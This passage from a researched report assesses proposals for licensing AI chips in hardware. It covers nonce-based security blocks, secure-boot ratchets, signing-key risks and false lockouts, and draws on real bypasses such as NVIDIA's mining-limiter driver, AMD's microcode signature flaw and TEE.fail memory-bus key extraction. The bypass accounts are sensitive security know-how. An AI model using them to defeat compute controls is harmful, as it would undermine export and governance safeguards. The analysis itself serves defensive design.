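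Sometimes engineers don't use a random generator at all. Payment terminals must send each bank card an "unpredictable number", and *Chip and skim* reports that some makers produced it from a counter, the time of day or their own algorithm. A blog post with the same title gives four such numbers from one customer's disputed withdrawals. They shared 17 of their 32 bits, and the other 15 looked like a counter. A criminal who could predict the number could collect a card's answers and use them later.

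### Variants that drop one assumption

Petrie accepts that random-number generators are difficult to verify and also worries about unknown weaknesses in signature algorithms. The 2025 paper therefore sketches three other kinds of block, which a designer could mix with the main kind on the same chip.

| Kind of block | Source of the nonce | Permanent contents | A weakness its copies could share |
|---|---|---|---|
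| Main design | Random generator | Public key | Interference with the generators |
| Antifuse counter | Block ID and licence count | Public key, ID and count | Loss of the programming voltage |
| Symmetric key | Random generator | A secret 256-bit key | Theft of the issuer's copies of the keys |
| No cryptography | Random generator | 10,000 secret bits | Theft of the issuer's copies of the bits |

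The antifuse version replaces the random number with a block ID and a count of licences used. Several blocks would probably share the circuit that supplies the programming voltage, so an attacker who disabled that circuit could stop the count in all of them, unless each block checked its own writes.

A counter is also predictable. The main design's blocks have no secret to sign nonces with, so the issuer can't tell whether a nonce came from a chip or the owner made it up. Made-up nonces are useless if the real ones are random, but with a counter, an owner can work out the next hundred nonces and ask for licences in advance. To prevent this, the issuer would have to keep its own count for each block and sign only the next number.

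However, the ID ties each licence to one block. With random nonces, a licensed owner could pass off a smuggled chip's requests as those of a legitimate chip. The issuer could limit the total number of licences but could not choose which chips ran unless another part of the chip authenticated the nonces.

In the symmetric version, the block and the issuer share a secret key, which the issuer uses to authenticate the nonce with AES, a standard encryption algorithm. This also ties the licence to a particular block. The issuer must keep a copy of every key. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the keys would take up 320 gigabytes, which is easy to store but would be very valuable to a thief. An attacker might also extract keys from the chips, so Petrie would give each block a different one.

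Petrie gives the area of a protected AES circuit as 20 square micrometres on a 40 nm process. This is almost certainly a misprint, because that area fits only a few dozen gates and AES needs well over a thousand. A realistic circuit with several thousand gates would still be no larger than the signature checker, so the variant's area is still acceptable.

The last variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer writes 10,000 secret bits into the block's antifuses, and the issuer keeps a copy. The nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence consists of the bits at those positions, so each licence reveals part of the secret. Petrie assumes monthly licences and few restarts, which means about 100 licences in five years and at most 5,000 revealed bits. By then an owner knows about 25 of the 50 bits that a new nonce selects. Guessing the other 25 takes up to 2^25 (about 34 million) attempts,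 or roughly a year at one attempt per second.

This calculation assumes that every nonce leaves exactly 25 bits unknown. Some leave fewer, and an owner who gets a new nonce after each wrong guess benefits from the easier ones. With a new nonce each time, each of the 50 bits has a three in four chance of being right, so a guess succeeds with probability 0.75^50, or about one in 1.8 million. If each attempt takes two seconds, one to generate the nonce and one to check the answer, the owner needs about six weeks on average to get past a single block.

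The owner can work on all the blocks at once but has to wait for the slowest. With 1,000 such blocks, the wait is about ten months, so the published estimate of a year is roughly right for a whole chip. An owner who succeeded would gain only one month's allowance.

### Whether one flaw opens every block

The case for thousands of blocks depends on the attacker having to defeat them one at a time. Petrie imagines a secret project with a budget of $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the project would have to defeat at least 100 million blocks, which leaves at most $10 for each, too little to pay for delicate physical work.

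Having many blocks on a chip also protects against attacks that work on most blocks but not all. If an attack succeeds on 99.9 per cent of blocks, and the failures are independent, it opens all 10,000 blocks on only about one chip in 22,000.

Petrie doesn't settle how many security blocks an attacker must defeat, writing "every single security block" in one place and "the majority" in another. The number depends on what the blocks control. Chipmakers already sell processors with some faulty cores switched off, so an attacker who opened the shared data routes and half the cores might have a working chip with half its cores. Blocks on routes that every calculation uses therefore give more protection than blocks inside individual cores.

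The larger doubt is about independence. Let *c* be the probability that an attacker finds a flaw common to all the blocks, and *p* the probability of defeating any one block when there is no such flaw. With *n* blocks, the attacker opens the whole chip with probability

c + (1 − c)p^n.

Adding blocks shrinks only the second term. If *c* is 1 per cent, the chance of a complete failure never falls below 1 per cent, even with 10,000 blocks. An attacker who finds the flaw once can use it on every chip of that design, so they can spend the whole $1 billion on finding it.

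Identical blocks share weaknesses. A mistake in the licence-checking logic would be in every copy. All the blocks trust the same public key, so anyone who obtained the matching private key could license them all. They may also share a power supply, through which Markettos and Moore disturbed several oscillators at once. Petrie argues that glitches are unreliable and that blocks could run their checks at random times, so that a single disturbance wouldn't affect them all. This argument works well for brief glitches, but less well for interference that an attacker can sustain for as long as they like.

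A saboteur in the supply chain could also weaken every block before the chips left the factory. Ansari considers this a more serious government threat than physical tampering with individual chips, because one backdoor would spread through a whole production run. Petrie would audit the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits. These checks should reveal added logic but may miss subtler changes. *Temperature-Based Hardware Trojan For Ring-Oscillator-Based TRNGs* (2019) describes a hidden "parametric" weakness, which alters the physical characteristics of a circuit instead of adding parts to it.

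To guard against shared flaws, Petrie proposes putting several different kinds of block on each chip. If four kinds each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, all four would fail together only once in 100 million cases. In practice, the flaws would not be fully independent. Three of the four kinds in the table need random nonces, so if an attacker controlled the random number generators, only the antifuse counter would still work. Petrie also suggests making different physical layouts from the same circuit description. This would complicate physical tampering, but a logical mistake in the description would appear in every layout.

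Each kind of block also has to control something that every workload needs, or an attacker could defeat the weakest kind and use only the parts of the chip it controls. If they all do, using several kinds of block is a much better defence than adding more copies of one kind. A chip with 500 blocks of each of four kinds would probably be safer than one with 10,000 identical blocks, and it would use less area. But it would take more work to design and test, and an honest owner's chip would stop if any one kind had a fault.

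### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have built Petrie's security blocks or tested them independently. In April 2026 Ansari graded both embedded off-switches and on-chip metering as "requires R&D". In July Ma and Forzani wrote in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) that enforcement mechanisms were still largely policy proposals. In September Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described operating licences for chips as a proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

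In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) wrote and tested circuit code for two GPU designs. It is the closest working example of nonce-based licensing, although it uses a stored key and a replay counter instead of nonces.

Ma and Forzani's own design slows down a chip that has lost permission by restricting parts of the GPU's memory system, but the chip still gives correct answers. In simulations of an A100, cutting one of these resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. A security block could control a limit like this instead of breaking a calculation. An accidental lapse would then be less damaging, but a thief would also have a slow, usable chip.

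Any of these designs would need a chipmaker's cooperation, and NVIDIA opposes built-in kill switches, arguing that they "create single points of failure". Petrie's blocks partly address this problem on the chip, because no single circuit controls everything. The problem remains at the issuer, where a stolen signing key could unlock every chip that trusts it, and losing every copy of the key could eventually stop all those chips.

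## Firmware, signing keys and physical attack

In most of the designs so far, the clock, counter and meter only supply numbers, which firmware uses to determine whether the chip may work. An owner who can load different firmware can leave out the licence check, and so doesn't need to stop the clock or restore an old record. Petrie's security blocks avoid this problem by checking licences in fixed circuits.

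### Secure boot and the version ratchet

Secure boot is a chain of checks that starts from code the owner can't change. On a typical chip it runs as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the chip runs its boot ROM, a short program that forms part of the silicon.
2. The boot ROM loads the firmware from flash memory, together with a version number and a signature that covers both.
3. It checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The key, or a hash of it, sits in the ROM or in fuses, where the owner can't replace it.
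4. It compares the version number with the ratchet and rejects anything below the stored minimum.
5. If both checks succeed, the firmware starts. It checks any further software it loads in the same way.
6. The licensing code looks for a licence and checks it with the issuer's public key.

In Petrie's 2024 design, the issuer's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware also protects the key. NVIDIA's H100 appears to have the necessary parts. Petrie quotes a product brief describing a separate component that authenticates the chip's firmware, blocks old versions and can revoke keys.

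The ratchet is necessary because signatures don't expire. Firmware that the manufacturer signed before it introduced licensing would still pass the signature check. Suppose version 6 is the first with licensing, version 8 has a flaw that lets an owner skip the licence check, and version 9 corrects it. Without the ratchet, an owner could avoid the licence check by installing version 5 or version 8.

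| Ratchet | Versions the chip accepts | Can the owner skip the licence check? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 9 | Yes, with version 5 or 8 |
| 6 | 6 to 9 | Yes, with version 8 |
| 8 | 8 and 9 | Yes, with version 8 |
| 9 | 9 only | Not through this flaw |

A chip with its ratchet at 6 may never have run version 8, and may even have gone into storage before that version existed. Years later, it will still accept version 8 because the signature is valid and its version number is above the minimum. Releasing version 9 doesn't change this until someone raises the chip's ratchet to 9, which normally takes an update that the owner can decline.

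Petrie proposes that the manufacturer test every release thoroughly and raise the ratchet with each security fix. Chips would then attest to the ratchet's value. Attesting only to the running version would be too weak, because the owner could run version 9 during the attestation and then go back to version 8. If the ratchet consists of fuses, each increase also uses at least one spare bit that might otherwise count licences.

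### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA made this kind of mistake in 2021. That February it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limiter that halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limiter was meant to keep miners from buying up the supply. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company said that "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver" because the driver, chip and firmware performed a secure handshake.

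The mining limiter on NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 lasted less than a month. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported that NVIDIA gave developers and Windows testers a driver that still contained internal code for removing the limiter in some configurations. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. NVIDIA withdrew it, but it had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing it. Users could bypass the limiter with a free download and no tampering, and a card without the limiter could earn about $5 a day. Some protection remained because other checks for mining apparently still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

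In April NVIDIA released a corrected driver and made it the minimum version for cards shipped from mid-May. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guesses that the company blew one or two eFuses on the new cards to make them reject older firmware. Cards already sold kept accepting the faulty driver.

The corrected driver had a lower version number (466.27) than the faulty one (470.05) because NVIDIA develops several branches at once. A ratchet that rejected versions below 466.27 would have accepted the faulty driver. Licensing firmware therefore needs a separate security version number that increases with every fix on any branch.

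Petrie expects licensing firmware to be simpler than the mining limiter, since it doesn't have to recognise a particular kind of work. That is probably right, but simpler firmware wouldn't have prevented this failure, which happened in NVIDIA's release process. Engineers working on a licensed chip will also want builds with the licence check switched off. The manufacturer could sign those builds with a separate key that only test chips accept.

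### Flaws in the code that checks signatures

The ratchet can exclude a bad release, but it can't protect against a mistake in the boot ROM. In April 2018, researchers disclosed a programming error in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. According to *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), anyone who could access a device's USB port and start it in recovery mode could run unverified code. Secure boot depends on the boot ROM code, which runs first, having no such errors. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that the ROM accepts small patches in the factory but none afterwards.

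NVIDIA's notice, which G5 Cyber Security's *Security Notice* reproduces, said that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely and that it did not affect the Tegra X2 or later chips. Neither point would help much with a licensed chip, because the likely attacker is its owner, who has physical access to it. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, warns that owners may have to withdraw and replace devices with this kind of flaw.

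Device makers can sometimes block access to a flaw they can't remove. Cisco, which used the Tegra X1 in some of its products, released an update that permanently disables recovery mode, even if a customer later returns to older software (Cisco 2018). Cisco's customers had good reason to install the update, but someone evading a licence would skip it and leave the flaw accessible.

*Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk Katze gave in December 2025, described a different unpatchable flaw in the recovery mode of the newer generation, the Tegra X2. Katze first had to physically extract the ROM's code from a chip. Every Tegra X2 has the same flaw, so others can use it without repeating that work.

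AMD's 2025 failure was in the cryptography protecting microcode, the internal instructions that control how a processor carries out a program's commands. AMD's Zen processors accept microcode updates only with a valid AMD signature. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google researchers who found that the signature check relied on a function that is safe for this purpose only if its key stays secret. Every processor needed the same key, so a leak from one would expose them all. The key was an example printed in a US government standard, and AMD had used it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4. With it, the researchers could forge updates that the processors accepted.

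AMD states in its bulletin that an attacker needs administrator access to the machine. That is an obstacle for an outsider, but the owner already has this access. The attack doesn't require opening the computer, and repeating it on another machine takes almost no additional work or money.

Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD sent a fix to its customers on 17 December, and the public announcement followed on 3 February 2025. The fix replaces the weak function and installs the new check before the processor can load a tampered update. A customer who rents part of a machine can confirm by attestation that the fix is in place, but the fix depends on the operator. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix needs new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer. Machines without that firmware cannot run microcode newer than the last compatible version, from October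 2025, and they keep the old check.

### Physical attacks on attestation

Some governance proposals would use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to prove what a computer is doing. A TEE is a protected area that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter, and it signs its reports with an attestation key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that had every available security update.

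Researchers worked out secrets by observing the traffic between the processor and its memory. Intel and AMD encrypt this traffic, but in current server processors the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result, and the researchers used these repetitions. An earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. When chipmakers extended protection to a terabyte for servers, they also gave up protection against replay.

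The equipment for the attack cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for such a setup in earlier work. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes. The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system's kernel, both of which an owner has.

Breaking Intel's attestation also broke NVIDIA's, although the researchers did not extract a key from a GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing system relies on attestation from the processor's TEE to verify the machine around the GPU. Once the researchers could forge the processor's reports, they could present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine, and pass NVIDIA's check while running work with no protection.

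Neither AMD nor Intel plans a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation because AMD's product isn't designed to resist physical attacks, and Intel (2025) also treats them as out of scope. Intel told the researchers that an update cannot change the memory encryption of current processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix needs new hardware, and adds that guarded data centres resist the attack better because outsiders can't reach the machines. This protection depends on the operator being honest. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's design also doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

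These results don't apply directly to an offline licence. A chip that checks its own licence doesn't rely on the host processor, and an issuer who knows each chip's public key can reject a report borrowed from another chip. A licensing program that ran in the host's TEE, like the Future of Life Institute's demonstration, would be much more exposed. The results may also be a more general warning about estimates of what a physical attack would cost, which security arguments often rely on. Here the estimate was about 170 times too high.

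### Who can sign

A chip with perfect firmware will still accept a licence from anyone who holds the issuer's private key. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from all of a group of regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two out of three. Suppose each signer has a 1 per cent chance a year of having its key stolen, and a separate 1 per cent chance of being unable to sign. If these events are independent, the results are as follows.

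| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can sign licences | Chance that the issuer can't |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring signatures from two of three regulators looks like the best compromise, but the figures overstate its benefits. If all three bought the same signing equipment, they could lose their keys through the same flaw. They may also be allies who would yield to the same political pressure.

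Joint signatures on licences also do not protect the manufacturer's key, which is more powerful than the keys that sign licences. The manufacturer's key signs the firmware, which contains both the licence check and the issuer's public key, so whoever controls it can remove the check or substitute another issuer. Petrie considers the possibility that someone steals this key, or that an employee plants a backdoor or signs modified firmware for someone else.

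The ratchet does not protect against a corrupt signer, because whoever signs the firmware also chooses its version number. Firmware signed with the highest permitted number would meet every later minimum. The manufacturer would have to revoke the signing key, and the chips that matter most would never receive the revocation.

A natural extension of Petrie's idea would be to require a second signature on the firmware, from the issuer or an independent auditor, with both public keys in the boot ROM. The second signature would add little unless the signer examined the code and confirmed that the signed file was built from it. Urgent fixes would take longer, but an international agreement may still need the second signature, because otherwise the government of the manufacturer's country could order the manufacturer to exempt some chips in secret.

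Fixing a public key in hardware stops the owner from replacing it, but also stops the issuer from replacing it if the matching private key is stolen. A chip can instead hold several public keys, each with a fuse that cancels it. If the key is stored in firmware, the issuer can replace it with an ordinary update. In either case, an owner who has the stolen private key can refuse the update that would cancel or replace the public key, and sign licences for their own chips.

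### Signature schemes that nobody can replace

All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in ECDSA, the signature scheme Petrie used when estimating the size of a security block. The newer US post-quantum standards are designed to resist attacks by such computers.

A mathematical discovery could also weaken a signature scheme, even without a quantum computer. If a government made the discovery in secret, the issuer might not learn of it until licensed chips were running forged firmware.

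A software update can change a website's algorithms, but not those in a boot ROM. If the algorithm in the ROM failed, anyone who could exploit the weakness could sign firmware for every chip of that design. Moving licences to a stronger algorithm wouldn't help, because the forged firmware would replace the code that checks them. The licence algorithm is easier to repair, as long as the firmware check still works.

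Petrie expected chips with built-in licensing hardware to take two to four years. If such chips then work for five years, a designer who starts now needs a signature algorithm that will stay secure well into the 2030s. Relying on ECDSA alone for that long would be hard to justify. The boot ROM could require two signatures from unrelated algorithms, one of them post-quantum, so that an attacker would have to break both. Firmware is large and a chip checks it only at start-up, so bigger signatures would hardly matter.

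Post-quantum signatures would cause two problems if each chip had thousands of security blocks. The first is data. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes, against 64 for ECDSA, so the signatures for a billion licences would take up 2.4 terabytes per renewal instead of 64 gigabytes. The second is that each block would need a larger circuit to check them. Signing one hash tree per chip would solve most of the data problem but not the circuit problem. Petrie's variants with a shared secret key, or with no cryptography, would avoid both because they don't use a public-key algorithm.

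### The DRM objection

The security researcher Rohlf (2024) argues that licensing AI chips is conceptually very similar to DRM, which has a poor record against people who own the device. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003) quotes Bruce Schneier's 2001 argument that all digital copy protection schemes can be broken, and "once they are ...". Rohlf adds that a state trying to escape export controls will invest far more than anyone who wants to unlock an iPhone, and that manufacturers will struggle to patch chips in an adversary's hands.

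The claim that breaks spread is true of some attacks and false of others, as the recent cases show.

| Failure | Work on each further device | Remedy for devices already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter | Installing a driver | None; the new minimum applied only to later cards |
| Tegra X1 boot ROM | Access to the USB port | None in the ROM; some products could disable recovery mode |
| AMD microcode | Running software as administrator | New firmware, if the operator installs it |
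| Forged TEE reports | None, once one key has leaked | Accepting only known processors or locations |
| Secrets in one TEE | Physical work on that machine | Guarded premises, until new hardware arrives |

Rohlf acknowledges that defeating every chip would be cheap if they all shared an exploitable software flaw, but could cost much more if an attacker had to extract a unique key from each one with custom equipment. The objection is strongest against licensing in firmware, where a single flaw can make every chip vulnerable.

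It is harder to say whether an owner will always find such a mistake. Rohlf thinks we should assume so, and that a licensing mechanism must be nearly perfect to have long-term value. Rohlf acknowledges that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor for keys, has largely held up, though nobody had as much to gain from breaking it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which supports on-chip licensing, concedes that commercial security features generally aren't built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. Near-perfection seems about the right standard for a system that has to hold back a government for ten years, but too strict for one that aims to make stolen chips hard to resell.

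States can spend more than pirates on breaking chips, but they have little reason to spend more than it would cost to get the same computation another way. Rohlf similarly observes that an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs. If unlicensed chips of similar quality are on sale, few attackers will bother with licensed ones, and the licensing scheme will fail even if no one breaks its chips.

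### Forced updates, repeated attacks and inspections

An expiring licence gives the issuer some power over patching that film studios lacked, because the issuer can refuse to renew it until the chip attests that its ratchet has moved past the flawed version. CNAS wants each chip to have a security module that stops the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware, so that users would have to install the fix.

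In the AMD case, almost seven weeks passed between the fix and the public announcement of the flaw. With licences of 5.8 days, an issuer could have required the fix on nearly every working machine before most attackers knew what it was for. There would still have been gaps, because a computer maker accidentally revealed in January that the patch existed, and AMD's target for fixing its newest server processors was April, two months after publication. For machines with those processors, the issuer would have had to choose between refusing to renew honest customers' licences and renewing them on firmware with a known flaw.

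Forced updates do much less against a flaw that the attacker keeps secret. AMD's first Zen processors came out in 2017, so the weak check was in use for about seven years before Google reported it. A government that found such a flaw in licensed chips could renew its licences normally, install every update that left the flaw in place, and wait. If the issuer then stopped renewing its licences, the government would use the flaw and need no further licences or updates. A state has good reason to keep such a flaw secret, whereas pirates usually sell or publish what they find, which gives the defender a chance to fix it.

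A physical attack has to be repeated on each chip, so a large number of chips helps the defender. Petrie gives priority to preventing attacks that work cheaply on thousands of chips, and expects delicate hardware modifications to be beyond many actors. For unlocking 100,000 chips to cost $1 billion, each chip would have to cost the owner $10,000 to unlock. The earlier estimate for resetting a chip's off-chip flash was $50, for an hour of skilled labour. The number of chips helps the defender if each chip's secrets are unique and well protected, but it doesn't help against a flaw in shared code.

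Inspections can catch physical tampering if it leaves a mark. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips a promising early step where inspectors can visit occasionally. If an owner has modified 1 per cent of 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 300 at random and recognises the marks has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one modified chip. But an attack through software may leave no mark on the hardware, and an owner who has openly stopped cooperating with the issuer won't admit inspectors.

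### What pay-TV did after a break

Kocher and colleagues argue that protection does not have to be unbreakable, and that protection for films should be able to recover after a break. Their example is credit cards, which used an insecure magnetic stripe, but card networks kept fraud below 0.1 per cent of transaction volume by detecting it and responding.

Pay-TV has the best record of doing so. *Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020) describes how satellite broadcasters put their secrets in a cheap smartcard that they could replace without replacing the receiver. In the mid-1990s pirates copied each new card within months. By mid-1995 the British broadcaster Sky was losing 5 per cent of its revenue to pirate cards, mostly sold by mail order from Dublin. New cards cost several dollars per subscriber, so the operators avoided issuing them more than once a year.

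Between card issues, the operators broadcast small programs that ran correctly on genuine cards and failed on copies. One system could change the master key for ten million customers with fewer than 50 messages. The industry also learned to hide features in its cards and activate them only after pirates broke the cards' security. Later cards had secret algorithms built into their circuits, so only a handful of laboratories could copy them. The operators hired many of those laboratories as consultants and pursued the main commercial pirates in court.

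DVDs had no such means of recovery. Their encryption was weak from the start, and Kocher and colleagues note that nobody could repair it without making every existing player obsolete. They proposed putting security code on each new disc so that later films could correct earlier weaknesses, though this would not undo copying that had already happened. They held patents on related techniques, and they were arguing for the approach, not reporting that it had worked.

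They also blame the incentives of DVD player manufacturers, who gained sales from customers who wanted to get round regional restrictions and lost nothing when someone broke their products. Anderson recalls that every vendor wanted the second most insecure player on the market. A chipmaker whose customers dislike licences could face a similar temptation. Petrie wants auditors and attackers from outside the industry to test the design.

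An AI chip could use several of these methods, including replaceable keys and dormant checks, but unlocked chips differ from pirate cards in two ways. A broadcaster can disable a pirate card by changing the signal it has to keep decoding, while a chip with its licence check removed needs nothing more from the issuer. Broadcasters could also buy pirate cards and take them apart, whereas a government running unlocked chips in a closed facility has no reason to sell one.

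The tolerable losses also differ. Sky survived losing 5 per cent of its revenue. If 5 per cent of a million licensed AI chips escaped control, those 50,000 chips could perform about 6×10^26 useful operations in a year at the rate assumed earlier, enough for six training runs at the threshold in the revoked US order.

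## When a licence locks out its rightful owner

A false lockout happens when a chip stops or slows down even though its owner holds a licence and has kept to its terms. Rules that stop more evaders tend to cause more false lockouts, because a chip usually can't distinguish failed memory from a deliberately erased record, or a flat battery from clock tampering.

### How often it would happen

Suppose that in an average year 0.1 per cent of chips lose their licence record by accident, 0.3 per cent develop a clock fault, and 0.6 per cent have usage meters that disagree. These rates are assumptions, as nobody seems to have published figures for licensed AI chips. A lenient chip would stop working only if it lost its record, while a strict one would stop for any of the three faults.

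The effect on a cluster depends on how long each lockout lasts. If a cluster has N independent lockouts a year and each lasts T years, the chance that every chip is working at a given moment is e^(−NT). For 100,000 chips:

| Faults that stop a chip | Lockouts a year | Every chip working, if a lockout lasts an hour | Every chip working, if it lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost record | 100 | 99% of the time | 76% |
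| Lost record or clock fault | 400 | 96% | 33% |
| Lost record, clock fault or meter disagreement | 1,000 | 89% | 6% |

On the strictest setting, a training run that needed all 100,000 chips could hardly ever proceed if the issuer took a day to reply. Spare chips would nearly eliminate the problem, because only about three chips would be unavailable at a time.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could disrupt training on thousands of chips. But operators of large clusters already cope with frequent failures. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about 17 a year for every 100 GPUs. The strictest setting in the table would add one more a year for every 100. A lockout is a greater burden than an ordinary failure because an operator can repair or replace a broken chip alone, but needs the issuer to unlock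 a chip that its licence has locked.

Petrie's security blocks would have to be extremely reliable. At 10,000 blocks per chip, the cluster would have a billion of them. If one block in a million failed each year, and any failure stopped its chip, block failures alone would cause 1,000 lockouts a year. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects chipmakers to control the risk with the methods they use for other circuits.

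All these figures assume independent faults. Spare chips are no help when the same fault stops every chip at once.

### The PlayStation clock faults

On 1 March 2010 many older PlayStation 3 consoles stopped working properly because their internal clocks treated 2010 as a leap year. Their dates jumped back about ten years. Owners couldn't sign in to Sony's network, and some games wouldn't start even offline. Sony advised people not to use the affected consoles until it had a fix. About a day later the clocks passed the non-existent 29 February, and the consoles recovered by themselves.

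Nobody had attacked the consoles, and a second console of the same model would have failed too. A licensed AI chip with this fault could have fared worse, because if it rejected any clock reading earlier than the last one it had saved, it might have stayed locked until the issuer intervened. A cluster with two unrelated clock designs would at least have kept some of its chips running.

The PlayStation 4 had a slower version of the problem. A small battery kept its clock running while the console was unplugged. If the battery died, the console had to get the time from Sony's servers before it would run games, including games on disc. In early 2021, game preservationists pointed out that every console's battery would eventually die and that Sony would eventually switch off the servers. Users found that a system update in September 2021 had removed this requirement.

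Sony lost little by relaxing the check, whose apparent purpose was to keep the dates on players' achievements accurate. An issuer of AI licences would lose far more by ignoring a failed clock. The issuer would also need a plan for its own closure, such as a final licence with no limit, because otherwise working chips would stop running when it closed.

### Prepaid electricity meters

The prepaid electricity meter is the closest thing to offline licensing at scale. About 70 million meters in more than 40 countries follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), according to Kelly in Infrastructure News. The customer buys electricity and receives a 20-digit number called a token. As Eskom's *Prepayment Operation* describes, the customer types the token into a keypad on the meter. The meter, which needs no network connection, adds the purchase to its remaining credit, subtracts what the household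 uses and cuts off the supply when the credit reaches zero.

SASO's *Electricity Metering* (2019), a draft from the Saudi standards body, reproduces the international standard for these tokens. Each credit token has 66 bits:

| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Class and subclass | 6 | Distinguish credit for electricity, water, gas or time from other instructions |
| Random number | 4 | Makes tokens for identical purchases differ |
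| Token identifier | 24 | Gives the minute of issue, counted from a base date |
| Amount | 16 | Gives the energy bought, in steps of 0.1 kWh for ordinary purchases |
| Checksum | 16 | Exposes a mistyped digit or the wrong key |

The vendor encrypts the token under a key that the meter also holds. The token identifier serves as a licence ID. The meter keeps at least the last 50 identifiers it has accepted in secure nonvolatile memory. It rejects a token whose identifier is on the list or is lower than every identifier on it. The factory fills the list with the date of manufacture, so a new meter won't accept tokens issued before then. These checks don't require the current date, because the meter only compares identifiers with one another.

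This list is less strict than the rule in Petrie's basic design. If a customer buys one token at nine o'clock and another at ten, and enters the later one first, the meter will still accept the earlier one. Petrie's chip would reject the earlier token because its ID is lower than the highest one used. With the list, each token still works only once. Fifty identifiers take up just 150 bytes, so an AI chip with a little protected rewritable memory could keep a similar list, and its owner would lose fewer licences.

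The standard also favours keeping the power on. Unless the supplier specifies otherwise, a meter that has detected tampering still accepts tokens. Suppliers can choose keys that expire, but the guidance recommends keys that don't. These choices suit electricity, where a technician can visit a suspicious meter and the supplier loses only the price of the power. An issuer trying to stop a government from training a forbidden model would need stricter rules.

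### The 2024 rollover

A 24-bit count of minutes lasts almost 32 years. The count that began on 1 January 1993 reached its maximum, 16,777,215, at 20:15 on 24 November 2024. A token issued a minute later would carry the number zero, and every meter still on the 1993 count would reject it as old. Customers with those meters would lose power once their existing credit ran out.

A meter had to clear its list of used identifiers before it could accept tokens from a new count. This was an erasure of the kind described earlier, and alone it would have made old tokens usable again. The STS Association, the industry body for the standard, explains that each meter therefore also needed a new key, so that it would reject tokens made with the old one.

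The customer or a technician had to enter the new key by hand. A token can carry only 32 bits of it, so a 64-bit key normally takes two tokens and a 128-bit key takes four. If someone entered only some of the tokens, the meter abandoned the change after three to ten minutes. The new count starts in 2014 and, according to the STS Association's *Token Identifier (TID)*, will run out in November 2045.

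The industry had plenty of warning. The standard recommended that manufacturers use the 2014 count in new meters from that year, and that utilities finish resetting old ones at least a year before the deadline. But the STS Association's *Chairman’s Report* (2020) described the early uptake as slow. Six months before the deadline, its *Chairman’s Report* (2024) counted 1,922 users of the system, such as utilities, with meters to reset. The association had failed to get a notice to 21 per cent of them. Those users were probably small, since the *Chairman’s Report* (2023) had put the association's coverage at around 99 per cent of installed meters.

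South Africa had about 12 million of the meters. Parliament of South Africa's *COGTA Committee Concerned About Looming Deadline* (2024) reports that utilities had reset more than 90 per cent three weeks before the deadline. It gives the remainder as both 8.5 per cent and "over 300 000" meters, which roughly agree only if the percentage refers to the 4.6 million meters that municipalities manage.

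Three days after the deadline, Eskom (2024), the national electricity company, announced that it had converted all its prepaid customers. In the same announcement, it counted about 5.5 million customers buying electricity with the new codes and 1.7 million who weren't buying any, so "converted" seems to describe Eskom's records more than the meters in people's homes. Eskom gave customers with problems until 13 December to get help. The Citizen's *Eskom issues final warning to prepaid users* (2024) had reported that a replacement meter could cost a customer up to R12,000, roughly $660.

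The changeover also prompted about 400,000 customers who had previously bought no electricity to start buying it. Eskom linked some of the remaining cases to bypassed or tampered meters. A household that has bypassed its meter keeps its power whether or not the meter accepts tokens, much as a chip with its licence check removed can run without a licence from the issuer.

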